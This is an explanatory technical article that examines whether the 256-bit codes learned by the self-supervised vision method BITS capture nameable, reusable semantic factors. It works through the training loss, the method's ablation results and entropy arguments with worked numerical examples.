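# Do the binary codes learned by self-supervised vision models capture reusable semantic factors?

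## What is a binary code of an image, and what would make its bits reusable factors?

A binary code of an image is a string of zeros and ones that a computer model assigns to the image. Each digit is one bit, and its two possible values sort any collection of pictures into two groups. Programs that search large image collections use such codes because computers can compare them very quickly, and for that purpose it hardly matters what the pictures in a group have in common. A more ambitious idea is that each bit could stand for a property people recognise, such as whether a person appears in the picture, and could stand for the same property whether the picture shows a fish, a dog or a trumpet.

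Zaher, Moummad and colleagues (2026) reported in *Self-Supervised Learning as Discrete Communication* that a model can learn codes of this kind without human labels. They described the codes learned by their method, BITS, as a "compact and informative discrete language" whose elements capture semantic factors shared by different classes of object. A semantic factor is a property of the depicted scene that people can name. Whether the codes do capture such factors depends on the values their bits take across many classes. A small invented example illustrates this with eight photographs, four of a tench (a freshwater fish) and four of a French horn, and a three-bit code.

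| Photographs | Code of one | Code of another |
|---|---|---|
| Tench held by an angler | 011 | 010 |
| Tench alone | 000 | 001 |
| French horn with a player | 110 | 111 |
| French horn alone | 101 | 100 |

The leftmost bit is 0 for every fish and 1 for every horn. We call it a class bit because the object class fixes its value, so it cannot distinguish one fish photograph from another. The middle bit is 1 whenever a person appears, whatever the object, and would therefore count as a reusable factor. The rightmost bit also splits the photographs evenly, but it follows neither the class nor the person. Suppose nobody can find any other feature that the four photographs with a 1 share and the other four lack. We call this the stray bit. It still helps identify the photographs, because the three bits together give each of the eight a different code.

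### Learning from two views

Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled images, using a task made from the images themselves. A program makes two views of a photograph by randomly cropping, recolouring or blurring it. One view of the angler might show the whole riverbank and the other only the head of the fish in altered colours. The network has to produce similar outputs for both views, which it can do only by encoding something about the content that survives the changes.

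The network has two parts. The backbone, by far the larger, turns an image into a vector of real numbers, called a continuous representation, which engineers later use for tasks such as classification. A small projection head takes this vector as input, and its output is used only in training.

A network trained only to make views of the same image agree can do so by giving every image the same output, in which case it learns nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and methods differ mainly in how they prevent it. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a widely used method that trains two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student receives all the views, including small crops, and learns to predict the output of the teacher, which receives only large crops. Each copy outputs a list of scores, which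 DINO converts into proportions that add up to one. The teacher's weights change only by moving slightly towards the student's after each training step, which makes them a slow average of the student's past weights. When Caron and colleagues copied the student's weights outright, training did not converge. To prevent collapse, DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores, which keeps any one score from dominating, and then exaggerates the remaining differences, which keeps the proportions from becoming nearly equal.

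This balance takes careful tuning. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying DINO via Coding Rate Regularization*, removed most of the machinery. Their SimDINO compares the vectors of student and teacher directly, by squared distance, and rewards the student for a high coding rate, a measure of how widely a set of vectors spreads over different directions:

R = ½ log det(I + (d/ε²) Γ)

Here Γ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, d is the number of dimensions, I is the identity matrix and ε is a setting the researcher chooses. If all images receive the same vector, Γ is zero and so is R. For example, suppose there are two dimensions, the total variance is 1 and d/ε² = 4. The determinant is 5 × 1 = 5 if all the variance lies along one direction, and 3 × 3 = 9 if it is split evenly between two. The training objective therefore explicitly penalizes the student for collapse and for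 concentrating the variance in a few directions.

BITS builds on SimDINO but has the student predict 256 binary values that come from the teacher's projection head. The binary code therefore comes from the part of the network that later tasks do not use, and the backbone still outputs real numbers.

### Codes for searching and codes for describing

Binary codes are much older than BITS, and most were never meant to be read. The usual way to compare two codes is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. In the table, the angler's fish with code 011 is at distance 1 from the horn with code 111 and at distance 2 from the fish with code 000. A computer can calculate this distance in very few operations.

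In *Semantic Hashing* (2007), Salakhutdinov and Hinton used binary codes to search text. Standard search methods of the time compared the words of two documents, so they could not detect that "Wolfowitz resigns" and "Gonzales quits" are similar news. Salakhutdinov and Hinton trained a network to compress a document's word counts into a narrow layer, for example of 32 units, and to reconstruct the counts from it. During training they added noise to the input of these units, which pushed each unit's output towards 0 or 1. The code served as an address in the computer's memory. Documents on similar subjects received addresses that differed in only a few bits, so a program could find a document's neighbours by flipping a few bits of its address and looking up what was stored there, in a time that did not grow with the size of the collection.

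A year later Torralba, Fergus and Weiss (2008), in *Small Codes and Large Image Databases for Recognition*, applied the approach to images. Saving memory was a large part of the appeal. At 256 bits per image, the codes for their 12.9 million web pictures fit into about 0.4 gigabytes. They computed each code from 384 real numbers, which would take roughly 20 gigabytes for the whole collection at ordinary precision. They also compared learned codes with an older technique, locality-sensitive hashing, which derives its bits from random projections of the data. The learned codes did better at short lengths, but with enough bits all the methods retrieved about equally well. Random projections have no intended meaning and still support good search, so successful retrieval is weak evidence that single bits mean something.

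Other researchers wanted bits that mean something. They speak of visual attributes, which Parikh, Kovashka and colleagues (2012) define as properties that are observable in images, are named by people and typically occur in many object categories, such as "striped" or "four-legged". *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (Farhadi, Endres and colleagues, 2009) explains why attributes are useful even to a system that already recognises objects. With them, the system can describe an unfamiliar kind of animal as hairy and four-legged, or report that a particular dog is unusual because it has spots. The lay summary of *Self-Supervised Learning as Discrete Communication* describes the bits of BITS in a similar way, as switches that react to a person, an animal or some other pattern.

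If the bits worked like that, a user could read off what a model has detected in a picture, or find all pictures with people in them by fixing a single bit. It would also be easier to check what a decision depends on. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that classifies pictures from small patches, and looked at which patches most influenced each class. For the tench, these often showed human fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold this fish up when photographing it. Finding this took a specially built network, but in a simple classifier that used a code with a person bit, the same dependence would show up as a large weight on that bit.

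### Entropy and mutual information

Two quantities from information theory recur in all work on such codes. The marginal entropy of a bit says how evenly it splits the images. If the bit is 1 for a share p of them, its entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A bit's entropy is 1 if it splits the images evenly and 0 if it never changes. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), Yang, Yau and colleagues marked the faces in 1.4 million photographs from ImageNet, the collection of 1,000 object classes on which DINO and BITS train. They found at least one face in 17% of the photographs. A bit that signalled visible faces without error would therefore have an entropy of about 0.66, so a bit can be meaningful without splitting the images evenly.

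Joint entropy is the entropy of several bits taken together. The three bits in the example have a joint entropy of 3, the maximum, because all eight codes occur equally often. If the stray bit were a copy of the person bit, each bit would still have a marginal entropy of 1, but the joint entropy would fall to 2.

The mutual information between two variables, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is the number of bits of uncertainty about one that knowing the other removes. Half of the eight photographs show a person, so without the code there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given photograph does. The person bit removes all of this uncertainty, so its mutual information with the presence of a person is 1 bit, while the stray bit removes none and has a mutual information of 0. A bit that was right for three of the four photographs with a person and three of the four without would leave 0.81 bits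 of uncertainty, so its mutual information would be only 0.19 bits despite its 75% accuracy.

Mutual information is also used to train these codes, but for a different purpose. BITS aims for high mutual information between the codes of two views of the same image. *Image Hashing via Cross-View Code Alignment in the Age of Foundation Models* (Moummad, Zaher and colleagues, 2025), from much the same group a few months earlier, presents a hashing method with the same aim. A code scores well on that goal if it stays the same across views of an image and differs between images. The stray bit could do both, so testing whether a bit has a meaning requires measuring its mutual information with something outside the model, such as a label for whether a person is present.

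### When a bit counts as a reusable factor

In *Automatic and Quantitative evaluation of attribute discovery methods*, Liu, Wiliem and colleagues (2016) asked of learned codes in general, "Do these binary codes really have meaning?" They treated a bit as a division of the images into two sets. In the traditional test they describe, a bit has meaning if people looking at the two sets can identify a visual concept that consistently separates them. This test is not quite enough to establish a reusable factor, because a bit that only marks a class, such as "fish" or "horn", would also pass. Under a stricter criterion, a bit captures a reusable factor if it varies within classes, a nameable property explains that variation, and the relation has the same direction in many classes, including classes that were not used to find it.

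Comparing pictures within a class rules out bits that only encode the class, but it works only where the factor being tested varies within that class. According to Yang and colleagues, faces appear in 97.5% of the bridegroom pictures and 0.1% of those of the rock beauty, a saltwater fish, so neither class is useful for testing whether a bit tracks people or just the class. Musical instruments are much better suited, with faces in 48% of the pictures, and in 110 of the 1,000 classes the share is between a quarter and a half. Many tench pictures include a hand, so a bit that responds to the fish will look like a person bit when we compare tench pictures with, say, pictures of birds alone. To tell the two apart, we have to compare tench pictures that include people with tench pictures that don't.

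To count as a reusable factor, a bit must match a nameable property, because a bit can split new images consistently without corresponding to anything in particular. Farhadi and colleagues deliberately produced such splits. They put a few randomly chosen classes or attributes on one side and a few on the other, trained simple classifiers on tens of thousands of these splits, and kept 1,000 that the classifiers could predict well on new images. These splits helped to tell objects apart, although most could be described only by listing what fell on each side.

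Some properties can be named but are not semantic factors, because they belong to the photograph more than to the scene. A bit might track brightness, or the share of green in the picture, across every class. Training on recoloured and blurred views discourages such bits, because their values would change from one view to the next, but it does not remove all of them. A plain background remains plain after cropping and recolouring. If most pictures of horns without players come from sales catalogues, where backgrounds are plain, a bit that tracks plain backgrounds will seem to track whether a person is present. Testing it on a picture of a player in front of a white wall would reveal the difference.

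A reusable bit should indicate a factor in the same direction in every class. Suppose a bit is 1 for held fish and for unattended horns, and 0 for the other photographs. Within each class, the presence of a person explains the bit completely. Over all eight photographs, however, the bit's mutual information with the presence of a person is zero, so a user would have to know the class before learning anything about people from the bit.

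Testing a bit on new classes guards against two errors, chance matches and correlated properties. A bit set by coin flips would match the presence of a person in all eight photographs, in one direction or the other, with a probability of 1 in 128, so a code of 256 such bits would contain two apparent person bits on average. Correlated properties are a problem that more pictures of the same classes do not fix. Farhadi and colleagues give the example of a wheel detector trained on cars, buses and trains, where wheels always come with metal. The detector may learn "metallic" and fail on a wooden carriage. They therefore selected image features that separate cars with visible wheels from cars without, did the same within each other class, and then tested on new classes. In the new classes, wheels and metal had a correlation of 0.17. Predictions for the two correlated at 0.56 when the detectors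 were trained on all features and at 0.28 when they were trained on the selected ones, so selection clearly reduced the confusion but did not eliminate it.

If no single bit carries the property alone, the same criterion applies to a code pattern, which is a particular combination of values on several bits. We should expect either a bit or a pattern to meet the criterion only to some degree. When Farhadi and colleagues had people label attributes, pairs of paid annotators agreed 84% of the time, so a bit that matched one person's labels that often would do about as well as a second person.

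## How does an image model learn a binary code without labels?

BITS is trained without using nameable properties, so any bit that meets the criterion for a reusable factor does so as a by-product of training. How likely this is depends on what the training objective rewards, and the objective is simple enough to work through by hand.

### One training step

The backbone in BITS is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and repeatedly combines information across them. It turns a view into 768 real numbers. The three-layer projection head converts these into 256 real numbers called logits, one for each bit of the code. The sigmoid function, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), then maps each logit a to a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 2 becomes 0.88.

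Student and teacher both go through these steps. Zaher and colleagues then threshold the teacher's probabilities at 0.5, setting anything above to 1 and everything else to 0, and use the resulting hard code as the target. They leave the student's probabilities as they are and treat them as predictions of the code that the teacher assigned to the other view. A student that receives only the head of the tench therefore has to predict 256 bits that the teacher computed from, say, the whole riverbank.

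The measure of error is binary cross-entropy:

L = −Σ [z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)]

The sum runs over the bits of the code, where z is the teacher's bit and p is the student's probability that the bit is 1. Each bit contributes the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the teacher's value. Suppose the code has only four bits and the teacher's code for the first view is 1011.

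| Bit | Teacher's bit, view 1 | Student's probability of a 1, view 2 | Probability of the correct value | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.74 |

The sum is 2.95. These figures use base-2 logarithms, so a student that output 0.5 for all four bits would get a sum of exactly 4, or 1 per bit. Programs normally use natural logarithms, which only rescales the numbers. The full loss adds the same calculation with the views swapped. If the teacher's code for the second view is 1010 and the student's probabilities for the first are 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, the second sum is 1.63 and the full loss is 4.57.

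Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss. With natural logarithms, the slope of the loss with respect to a logit is p − z. This slope is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 for the fourth bit in the table and −0.1 for the first, so the adjustment is largest where the student is most wrong. The slope for a single prediction never exceeds 1 in size.

The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. BITS adopts the settings of Wu and colleagues, in which each step at first moves the teacher 0.4% of the way towards the student. Many earlier methods for learning binary codes needed workarounds because thresholding a logit gives training no gradient to follow, since a small change in the logit usually yields the same bit. BITS avoids this problem because it thresholds only the teacher's outputs, and the teacher is not trained with gradients.

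### From mutual information to the loss

Zaher and colleagues derive this procedure from the goal of high mutual information between the codes of two views, Z₁ and Z₂:

I(Z₁; Z₂) = H(Z₁) − H(Z₁ | Z₂)

Computing the second term, the uncertainty that remains, would require the true probability of each possible code given each other one, and there are 2²⁵⁶ possible codes. However, any set of guessed probabilities Q gives an upper limit:

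H(Z₁ | Z₂) ≤ E[−log Q(Z₁ | Z₂)]

E is the average over images and views. The inequality holds because wrong probabilities give a higher average logarithmic loss than the right ones. Zaher and colleagues use the student's probabilities for Q and treat the bits as independent, so the probability of a whole code is the product of 256 bit probabilities. The negative logarithm of this product is the binary cross-entropy from the table. Reducing the loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty.

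The match is not exact, because the student's probabilities contain more detail than the bits of Z₂. The ceiling applies to the uncertainty that remains given those probabilities, but this matters little once they are close to 0 or 1. The independence assumption matters more. If two bits always change together, the sum counts their shared uncertainty twice, but the student can predict a copy of a bit as well as the original. Cross-entropy therefore does not favor 256 different bits over 256 copies of one bit, and it would reach zero if every image received the same code.

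Preventing this is the job of the first term, H(Z₁), the entropy of the codes over all images. It is just as hard to compute, and Zaher and colleagues replace it with the coding rate that SimDINO uses, applied here to the student's logits before any cut:

R = ½ log det(I + (B/ε²) A), where A = Cov(a/‖a‖)

B is the number of bits, a is the vector of logits for one view and ‖a‖ is its length. Dividing by the length means that only the vectors' directions matter. Training minimises the cross-entropy minus βR, where β is 0.1.

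Normalisation helps spread-out logits produce varied bits. Without it, a logit could vary a great deal and still be positive for every image, so its bit would always be 1. When all vectors have length 1, their total variance is 1 minus the squared length of their average, so the variance is largest when the logits average zero, the cut between bit values. Take two images with normalised logits (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Both have the code 11, and the total variance is only 0.02. Four images at (±0.71, ±0.71) have four different codes and a total variance of 1. If B/ε² is 4, the determinant is 1.08 in the first case and 9 in the second.

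The coding rate is still only a proxy for the entropy, though. A logit can average zero by being strongly positive for a few images and slightly negative for all the others, but its bit then splits the images very unevenly.

### The 256-bit limit

A code of B bits has at most B bits of entropy, so the mutual information between two such codes cannot exceed B bits. Zaher and colleagues describe the code as a message that passes from teacher to student through a channel of fixed capacity. A message of 256 ordinary real numbers, at 32 bits each, could in principle hold 8,192 bits, though how much of this it uses depends on the training. They argue that the binary code's tight limit discourages redundancy. If two bits encode the same thing, one adds no information and the mutual information stays below its maximum, so training should push the network to spread information across all the bits.

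This argument needs the limit to be tight, and on the training set it isn't. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images. The two views of an image are independent random alterations of it, so their codes can share only information about which image they came from, which is at most log₂ 1,281,167, or about 20.3 bits. In principle, 21 bits could give each training image its own code, and the other 235 could be copies of those without any loss of mutual information. The pressure towards different bits therefore comes almost entirely from the coding rate, which is used in place of mutual information and rewards spread in all 256 directions whether or not the images require it.

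The limit also applies only to the message, not to what the backbone's 768 numbers can encode. After training, users normally discard the projection head, which produces the code, so anyone who wants to study the bits has to keep the head.

### What happens when parts of the method change

Zaher and colleagues varied the parts of BITS one at a time and measured how well each resulting model could search ImageNet. They scored the searches by mean average precision (mAP), which has a maximum of 100. For each query image, a program ranks the other images by similarity. At each relevant image in the ranking, it calculates the share of results up to and including that image that are relevant. The average precision is the mean of these shares. If the only two relevant images come first and third, the shares are 1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 83%. The mAP is the mean of the average precision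 over all queries.

An image counts as relevant if it shares the query's class, and the similarities come from the backbone. The experiments therefore show how the training method affects the way the backbone arranges classes, but they do not test whether any bit has a meaning.

| Part varied | mAP by setting |
|---|---|
| Agreement on binary targets | per-bit cross-entropy 43.44; cosine 36.34 |
| Type of target | hard 43.44; soft with temperature 0.01: 43.19; 0.05: 43.06; 0.1: 43.28; 0.2: 43.06; 1: collapse |
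| Weight β of the coding rate, after 10 epochs only | 0.05: 0.22; 0.1: 10.46; 0.2: 7.21; 0.5: 1.1 |
| Number of bits | 128: 38.46; 256: 43.05; 512: 39.32 |
| Epochs between restarts of the projection head | 1: 45.21; 5: 49.68; 10: 50.64; 20: 50.47; no restarts: 43.44 |

Except in the test of β, all runs lasted 100 epochs (passes through the training images). Each setting has only one score, with no measure of how much repeated runs would differ. Changing only the learning rate at the end of training moved the score from 43.05 to 43.44, so differences of that size are weak evidence that one setting is better than another.

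The comparison with cosine agreement is the most informative about the loss, because the teacher's code is still binary but the student has to match it as a whole. The loss depends on the angle between the student's logits and the teacher's code, written with −1 in place of 0. If all 256 logits are equally large and one has the wrong sign, the cosine drops only from 1 to 0.992. Under cross-entropy, a student that gives the correct value a probability of 0.99 on 255 bits and 0.01 on the last has a loss of 3.7 from the 255 correct bits combined and 6.6 from the wrong one. This makes an error on one bit hard to offset with the others. The cosine variant's score of 36.34 was also below the 38.62 that SimDINO reached with real-valued targets in the same experiments. Binary targets did not help on their own, and the improvement appeared only when the student had to get each bit right separately.

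Cutting the targets exactly at 0.5 seems to matter much less. Zaher and colleagues also tried soft targets, for which they divided the teacher's logits by a temperature and applied a sigmoid, without rounding the resulting probabilities. A logit of 0.5 gives a target of 0.62 at temperature 1 and 0.99 at temperature 0.1. At temperature 1 training collapsed, which they attribute to ambiguous and unstable targets. At 0.1 nearly 97% of the targets were already above 0.99 or below 0.01, and the score was within 0.2 points of the hard-target score. The four temperatures that worked span a factor of 20 and all scored within 0.4 points of hard targets, although the paper describes the workable range as narrow and sensitive. Training evidently requires targets that are close to binary, and a hard cut is the simplest way to produce them.

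The score is far more sensitive to the weight of the coding rate, β. After ten epochs, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 left the score at 0.22, close to the roughly 0.1 expected from a random ranking with 1,000 classes. Raising β to 0.5 was almost as harmful, presumably because spreading out the logits then outweighed agreement between views. Ten epochs are too few to tell where these runs would have ended, but the results fit the derivation, in which neither term works without the other. Zaher and colleagues do not report a run without the coding rate. Moummad and colleagues tried this with their closely related objective, which they used to train 16-bit codes on top of an existing network, and the mAP on 100 ImageNet classes fell from 91.9 to 1.9.

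The effect of the number of bits is harder to explain. The score was four to five points lower with 128 or 512 bits than with 256. Limited capacity alone would not explain this, because 128 bits should be plenty for 1.3 million images and 512 should do at least as well as 256. Zaher and colleagues suggest that 128 bits limit what the model can represent and that 512 make the objective, especially the coding rate, hard to optimise. Another possible cause is that they kept β at 0.1 throughout. Wu and colleagues calculated for SimDINO that the weight of the coding rate should fall as the number of outputs rises. Their rule assumes a different agreement loss, but BITS is so sensitive to β that part of the peak at 256 may be due to a weight that suits 256 outputs.

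### Restarting the projection head

The largest gain in the table, from 43.44 to 50.64, came from replacing the projection head's weights with new random ones every ten epochs while leaving the backbone as it was. Zaher and colleagues were concerned that keeping the same head throughout training would lead the backbone to specialise in one particular code. Each new head starts with an arbitrary set of 256 yes/no divisions of the backbone's output, which the student has to learn to predict from other views. To do well under successive heads, the backbone has to encode content that is useful for many different codes.

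Even restarting the head after every epoch gave a better result than never restarting it, although such short intervals probably leave each head too little time to adapt. Intervals of 10 and 20 epochs gave nearly equal results. On specialised collections such as photographs of plants, the backbone trained with restarts did worse than the one trained without them until it was trained further on those collections.

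The same procedure made SimDINO's training diverge. Zaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the bounded slope of cross-entropy, which limits each bit's influence on training when the targets suddenly change. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately from the other differences between the two losses.

Each restart erases what the bits stood for, so bit 17 before a restart has no particular connection with bit 17 after it. With restarts every ten epochs from epoch 10 to epoch 90, the bits in the final code get their meanings only in the last ten epochs. A person bit in that code must have formed under the last head, on top of a backbone that had already trained for 90 epochs.

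Comparing the codes from successive heads could test whether the bits follow properties that are prominent in the backbone. If they do, successive heads should produce bits for the same properties, though perhaps at different positions in the code. If the bits are instead arbitrary divisions that happen to be stable across views, there is no reason to expect the same ones to recur. Zaher and colleagues do not report this comparison.

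### One prototype or many bits

BITS differs from DINO in how many outputs can be active for an image at once. DINO's projection head ends in 65,536 outputs, each of which scores how well the image matches a learned vector called a prototype. As Caron and colleagues describe, the network converts the scores s into proportions:

Pₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how unequal the proportions are. The teacher's temperature rises from 0.04 to 0.07 over the first 30 epochs. If one prototype scores 0.3 higher than another, its proportion is about 1,800 times as large at 0.04 and still 73 times as large at 0.07. The proportions must add up to one, so a larger share for one prototype leaves less for the rest. Zaher and colleagues therefore describe DINO as agreement around a single dominant prototype per image.

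Suppose pictures varied in 16 independent yes/no properties. A system with one prototype for each combination would need 2¹⁶, or 65,536, prototypes, which is all of DINO's outputs, whereas a binary code would need only 16 bits. The bits would also make explicit what the pictures have in common. If "tench with a person" and "French horn with a person" have separate prototypes, the targets for the two pictures share nothing, but a person bit gives them a shared element. Whatever the network learns about people from the tench picture can then help it predict the code of the French horn picture. This is the main reason to expect reusable factors from many-bit agreement.

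This gives a reason to expect reusable factors but doesn't guarantee them, because the loss allows images to share bits without requiring it, and bits with no clear meaning can satisfy it too. DINO also allows shared structure. Its prototypes are vectors in a 256-dimensional space, where the two prototypes for pictures with people could lie close together, and its proportions still give some weight to prototypes other than the dominant one.

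The retrieval scores don't show how much the number of active outputs matters. DINO scored 35.68 in the same experiments, nearly eight points below BITS without restarts, but the two methods also differ in how they prevent collapse. SimDINO uses the coding rate, as BITS does, but has no prototypes. A clean test would combine the coding rate with agreement on a single prototype.

*Information-Maximized Soft Variable Discretization for Self-Supervised Image Representation Learning* (2025) presented an alternative to the single prototype before BITS did. Its method turns each variable of the network's output into soft discrete values and uses a loss designed to reduce redundancy between variables. Like BITS, it comes with a claim about meaning, which is that discretisation makes the features explainable one variable at a time.

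### Tokens for missing patches

Self-supervised learning had already used discrete targets in methods that hide part of an image and train a network to fill it in. *BEiT* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2021) took the idea from language models, which learn by predicting missing words. Images have no ready-made words, and predicting the missing pixels directly tends to waste a model's capacity on fine detail and on relations between neighbouring pixels. BEiT therefore used an existing tokenizer, a separate network that represents an image as a 14 by 14 grid of tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192. The tokenizer had learned its vocabulary by compressing images into tokens and reconstructing the images from those tokens. BEiT's training procedure hides about 40% of the image patches, and the network predicts the token at each hidden position from the visible patches.

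Each of these tokens describes one patch, and the network chooses it from 8,192 mutually exclusive options, whereas the bits in BITS describe the whole image and any number of them can be 1. The token vocabulary is fixed before the main training begins, while the code in BITS changes along with the teacher. Because the tokens had to support reconstruction, they have to preserve information about appearance, including colour and texture. BITS has no such requirement, and training on recoloured and blurred views encourages it to discard some of that information.

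Later work relied less on pixels. *BEiT v2* (2022) trains its tokenizer by distillation, meaning that the tokenizer learns from another network's output, but its tokens still serve as targets for hidden patches. Zaher and colleagues initially left patches out of BITS because, they argued, a small patch does not naturally have several labels. In an appendix, they tried a hybrid with eight bits per patch, which reached an mAP of 47.03, compared with 38.33 for DINOv2, a successor to DINO that also trains on patches. Many-bit targets can evidently be useful for patches too, though it is unclear which eight yes/no properties would describe a small patch.

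### Code and replication

Neither the paper by Zaher and colleagues nor its ICML conference page links to code, and no other group seems to have published a replication or follow-up by early December 2026. The results above, including the large effect of restarts, therefore come from one group and one size of network. However, much of what a replication would need is public. BITS runs on the official SimDINO implementation, and Moummad and colleagues have released code for their version of the loss.

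## Must balanced, independent bits be meaningful bits?

Training in BITS rewards codes that agree between views of the same image and differ widely between images. If training works, each bit should split the images fairly evenly, and the bits should repeat one another as little as possible. Zaher and colleagues measured both properties and took the results as a sign that training had divided the information among the bits. But many codes have both properties even though none of their bits corresponds to anything we could name.

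### The measured entropies

The mean marginal entropy was about 0.9, which is the entropy of a bit that splits the images 32 to 68. This is an average, so individual bits may be more lopsided or perfectly even. To see how much the bits repeat one another, Zaher and colleagues also calculated the joint entropy of blocks of eight neighbouring bits, which was about 7.1 out of a maximum of 8.

The bits in a block share only about 0.1 bit of information, which is the gap between their joint entropy and the 7.2 bits that eight independent bits with an entropy of 0.9 each would have. Even if all of this came from one pair of evenly split bits, those two would agree on just 68% of the images, compared with 50% by chance. But the 0.9 is a rounded mean, so the true mean could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, and the shared information anywhere from zero to half a bit.

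The blocks also cover few pairs of bits. If they don't overlap, 32 blocks with 28 pairs each contain 896 of the 32,640 possible pairs. Because a bit's position in the code is arbitrary, these pairs resemble a random sample, so a typical pair must be close to independent. A small number of strong repetitions could still go undetected. If every bit had an exact copy at a random position, half the code would be redundant. But only 7 of the 255 other positions lie in the same block, so the average block entropy would fall by just 0.1 bit, the size of the gap in BITS. The coding rate makes exact copies unlikely, but the entropy figures alone do not rule them out.

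No one can measure the joint entropy of all 256 bits directly, either. Zaher and colleagues do not state which images they used for these figures. If they used ImageNet's validation set, its 50,000 images could have at most 50,000 different codes, so the measured joint entropy could not exceed log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Any code that gave each image its own string would reach this ceiling, whether it had 16 independent bits or 256.

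### Meaningless codes with the same statistics

A computer could flip 256 coins for each image and store the results as that image's code. Both entropies would be close to their maximum, and no bit would mean anything. Such a code would fail in BITS training because two views of an image would receive unrelated strings, but other codes avoid this problem.

If each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had its own random string of 256 bits, and every image carried the string of its class, each bit would depend only on the class. The marginal entropies would still be almost exactly 1, and the joint entropy of eight-bit blocks would average about 7.8 bits, more than in BITS. The code would also be stable, since cropping a picture rarely changes its class. Longer blocks would show that the bits are not independent, because 1,000 strings limit the joint entropy to about 10 bits, while 14 independent bits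 with an entropy of 0.9 each would reach 12.6. However, Zaher and colleagues report joint entropy only for blocks of eight bits.

The coding rate does not distinguish meaningful bits from meaningless ones either, because it stays the same when the logits rotate. A rotation Q changes the covariance matrix A to QAQᵀ, which leaves the determinant in the formula unchanged. The last layer of the projection head could apply any such rotation. Suppose eight images cover every combination of three properties (a person, an animal and an outdoor setting), and three logits of +0.58 or −0.58 record which properties are present. A rotation can place the first axis along the diagonal between the three old ones. The new first logit is then the sum of the old ones divided by √3, so its bit is 1 whenever at least two of the three properties are present. This bit splits the images evenly and the coding rate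 has not changed, but the bit does not match any property that people have a name for.

A rotation can even destroy information in the bits. If four images lie at (±0.8, ±0.6), rotating them by 45 degrees makes both bits encode only the first property. The joint entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, while the coding rate again stays the same.

The same objection applies to a measurement Zaher and colleagues made on the backbone. They calculated its effective dimension, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the 768 features. It was 250 for BITS without restarts of the projection head and 358 with them, against 233 for DINO and 156 for SimDINO. They describe the BITS features as more factorised, but eigenvalues do not change under rotation, so these numbers show that the variance is spread over more directions and do not establish whether any single feature follows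 a single property.

Bits can also mix without rotation, through the exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when two bits differ. In the fish and horn example, the XOR of the class bit and the person bit is 1 for held fish and unattended horns. On its own, it doesn't show whether a person is present. If this XOR replaces the person bit, the code loses no information, because the XOR and the class bit together determine the person bit. The two bits still split the images evenly and remain independent.

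XOR can make a code seem to hold much more information than it does. Eight independent, evenly split bits have 255 different XORs, counting the single bits. Each XOR splits the images evenly, and any two are independent. A 255-bit code made of these XORs, with logits of equal size, would reach the highest possible coding rate, because that rate depends only on pairwise covariances. Blocks of eight bits drawn at random from this code have an average joint entropy of about 7.2 bits, close to the BITS figure, although the whole code holds only 8 bits of information.

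### What agreement between views adds

Codes full of XORs would do badly in BITS training, which is the main reason to think its bits might be meaningful. Suppose the class bit and the person bit each have an independent 5% chance of changing between two views. Their XOR changes when exactly one of them does, which has a probability of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%. The lowest average cross-entropy a student can reach on an evenly split bit is the entropy of whether the bit changes, which is 0.29 at 5% and 0.45 at 9.5%.

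| Pair of bits | Joint entropy | Chance that each bit changes | Mutual information between views | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class; person | 2 | 5%; 5% | 1.43 | 0.57 |
| Class; class XOR person | 2 | 5%; 9.5% | 1.43 | 0.74 |

The mutual information is the same in both rows because either pair can be computed from the other. The goal from which Zaher and colleagues derive their method therefore doesn't favor the person bit over the XOR, but their loss does, because it treats the bits as independent. When the class bit changes, the XOR usually changes with it, and the loss counts this event twice. The penalty grows with the number of bits in the mixture. An XOR of eight such bits would change between views 28% of the time. The rotated bit for "at least two of three properties" would change 7.1% of the time, so it too does worse than a bit that follows one property.

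Mossel, O'Donnell and colleagues, in *Non-interactive correlation distillation, inhomogeneous Markov chains, and the reverse Bonami-Beckner inequality*, describe players who receive noisy copies of the same random string of bits. Each player outputs one bit and tries to match the others without communicating, much as a teacher and student try to agree on two views of an image. The paper reports a result of Alon, Maurer and Wigderson that if two players use the same rule, and it outputs 0 and 1 equally often, they can do no better than output the first bit of their strings. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) adds that copying a single bit, or its opposite, is the only optimal strategy.

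A related conjecture, open since 2013, concerned information instead of agreement. In *Dictators are most informative*, Vu and Tran (2026) proved that among all one-bit summaries of a random string, evenly split or not, a single bit of the string retains the most information about a noisy copy. *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026) gives another proof and cites an earlier theorem for the case closest to BITS, in which one bit summarises each of two noisy copies. For summaries of two to seven bits, *The Most Informative Bit and Beyond* (2026) conjectures that copying single bits is still best.

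If images were like these random strings, with nameable properties as their bits, training would favour bits that each follow one property. The theorems assume that the properties are independent, evenly split and equally likely to change between views, and photographs meet none of these conditions. For example, cropping often removes a small object but leaves the lighting and the setting, so a bit for the kind of setting can be more stable than a bit for a person at the edge of the picture.

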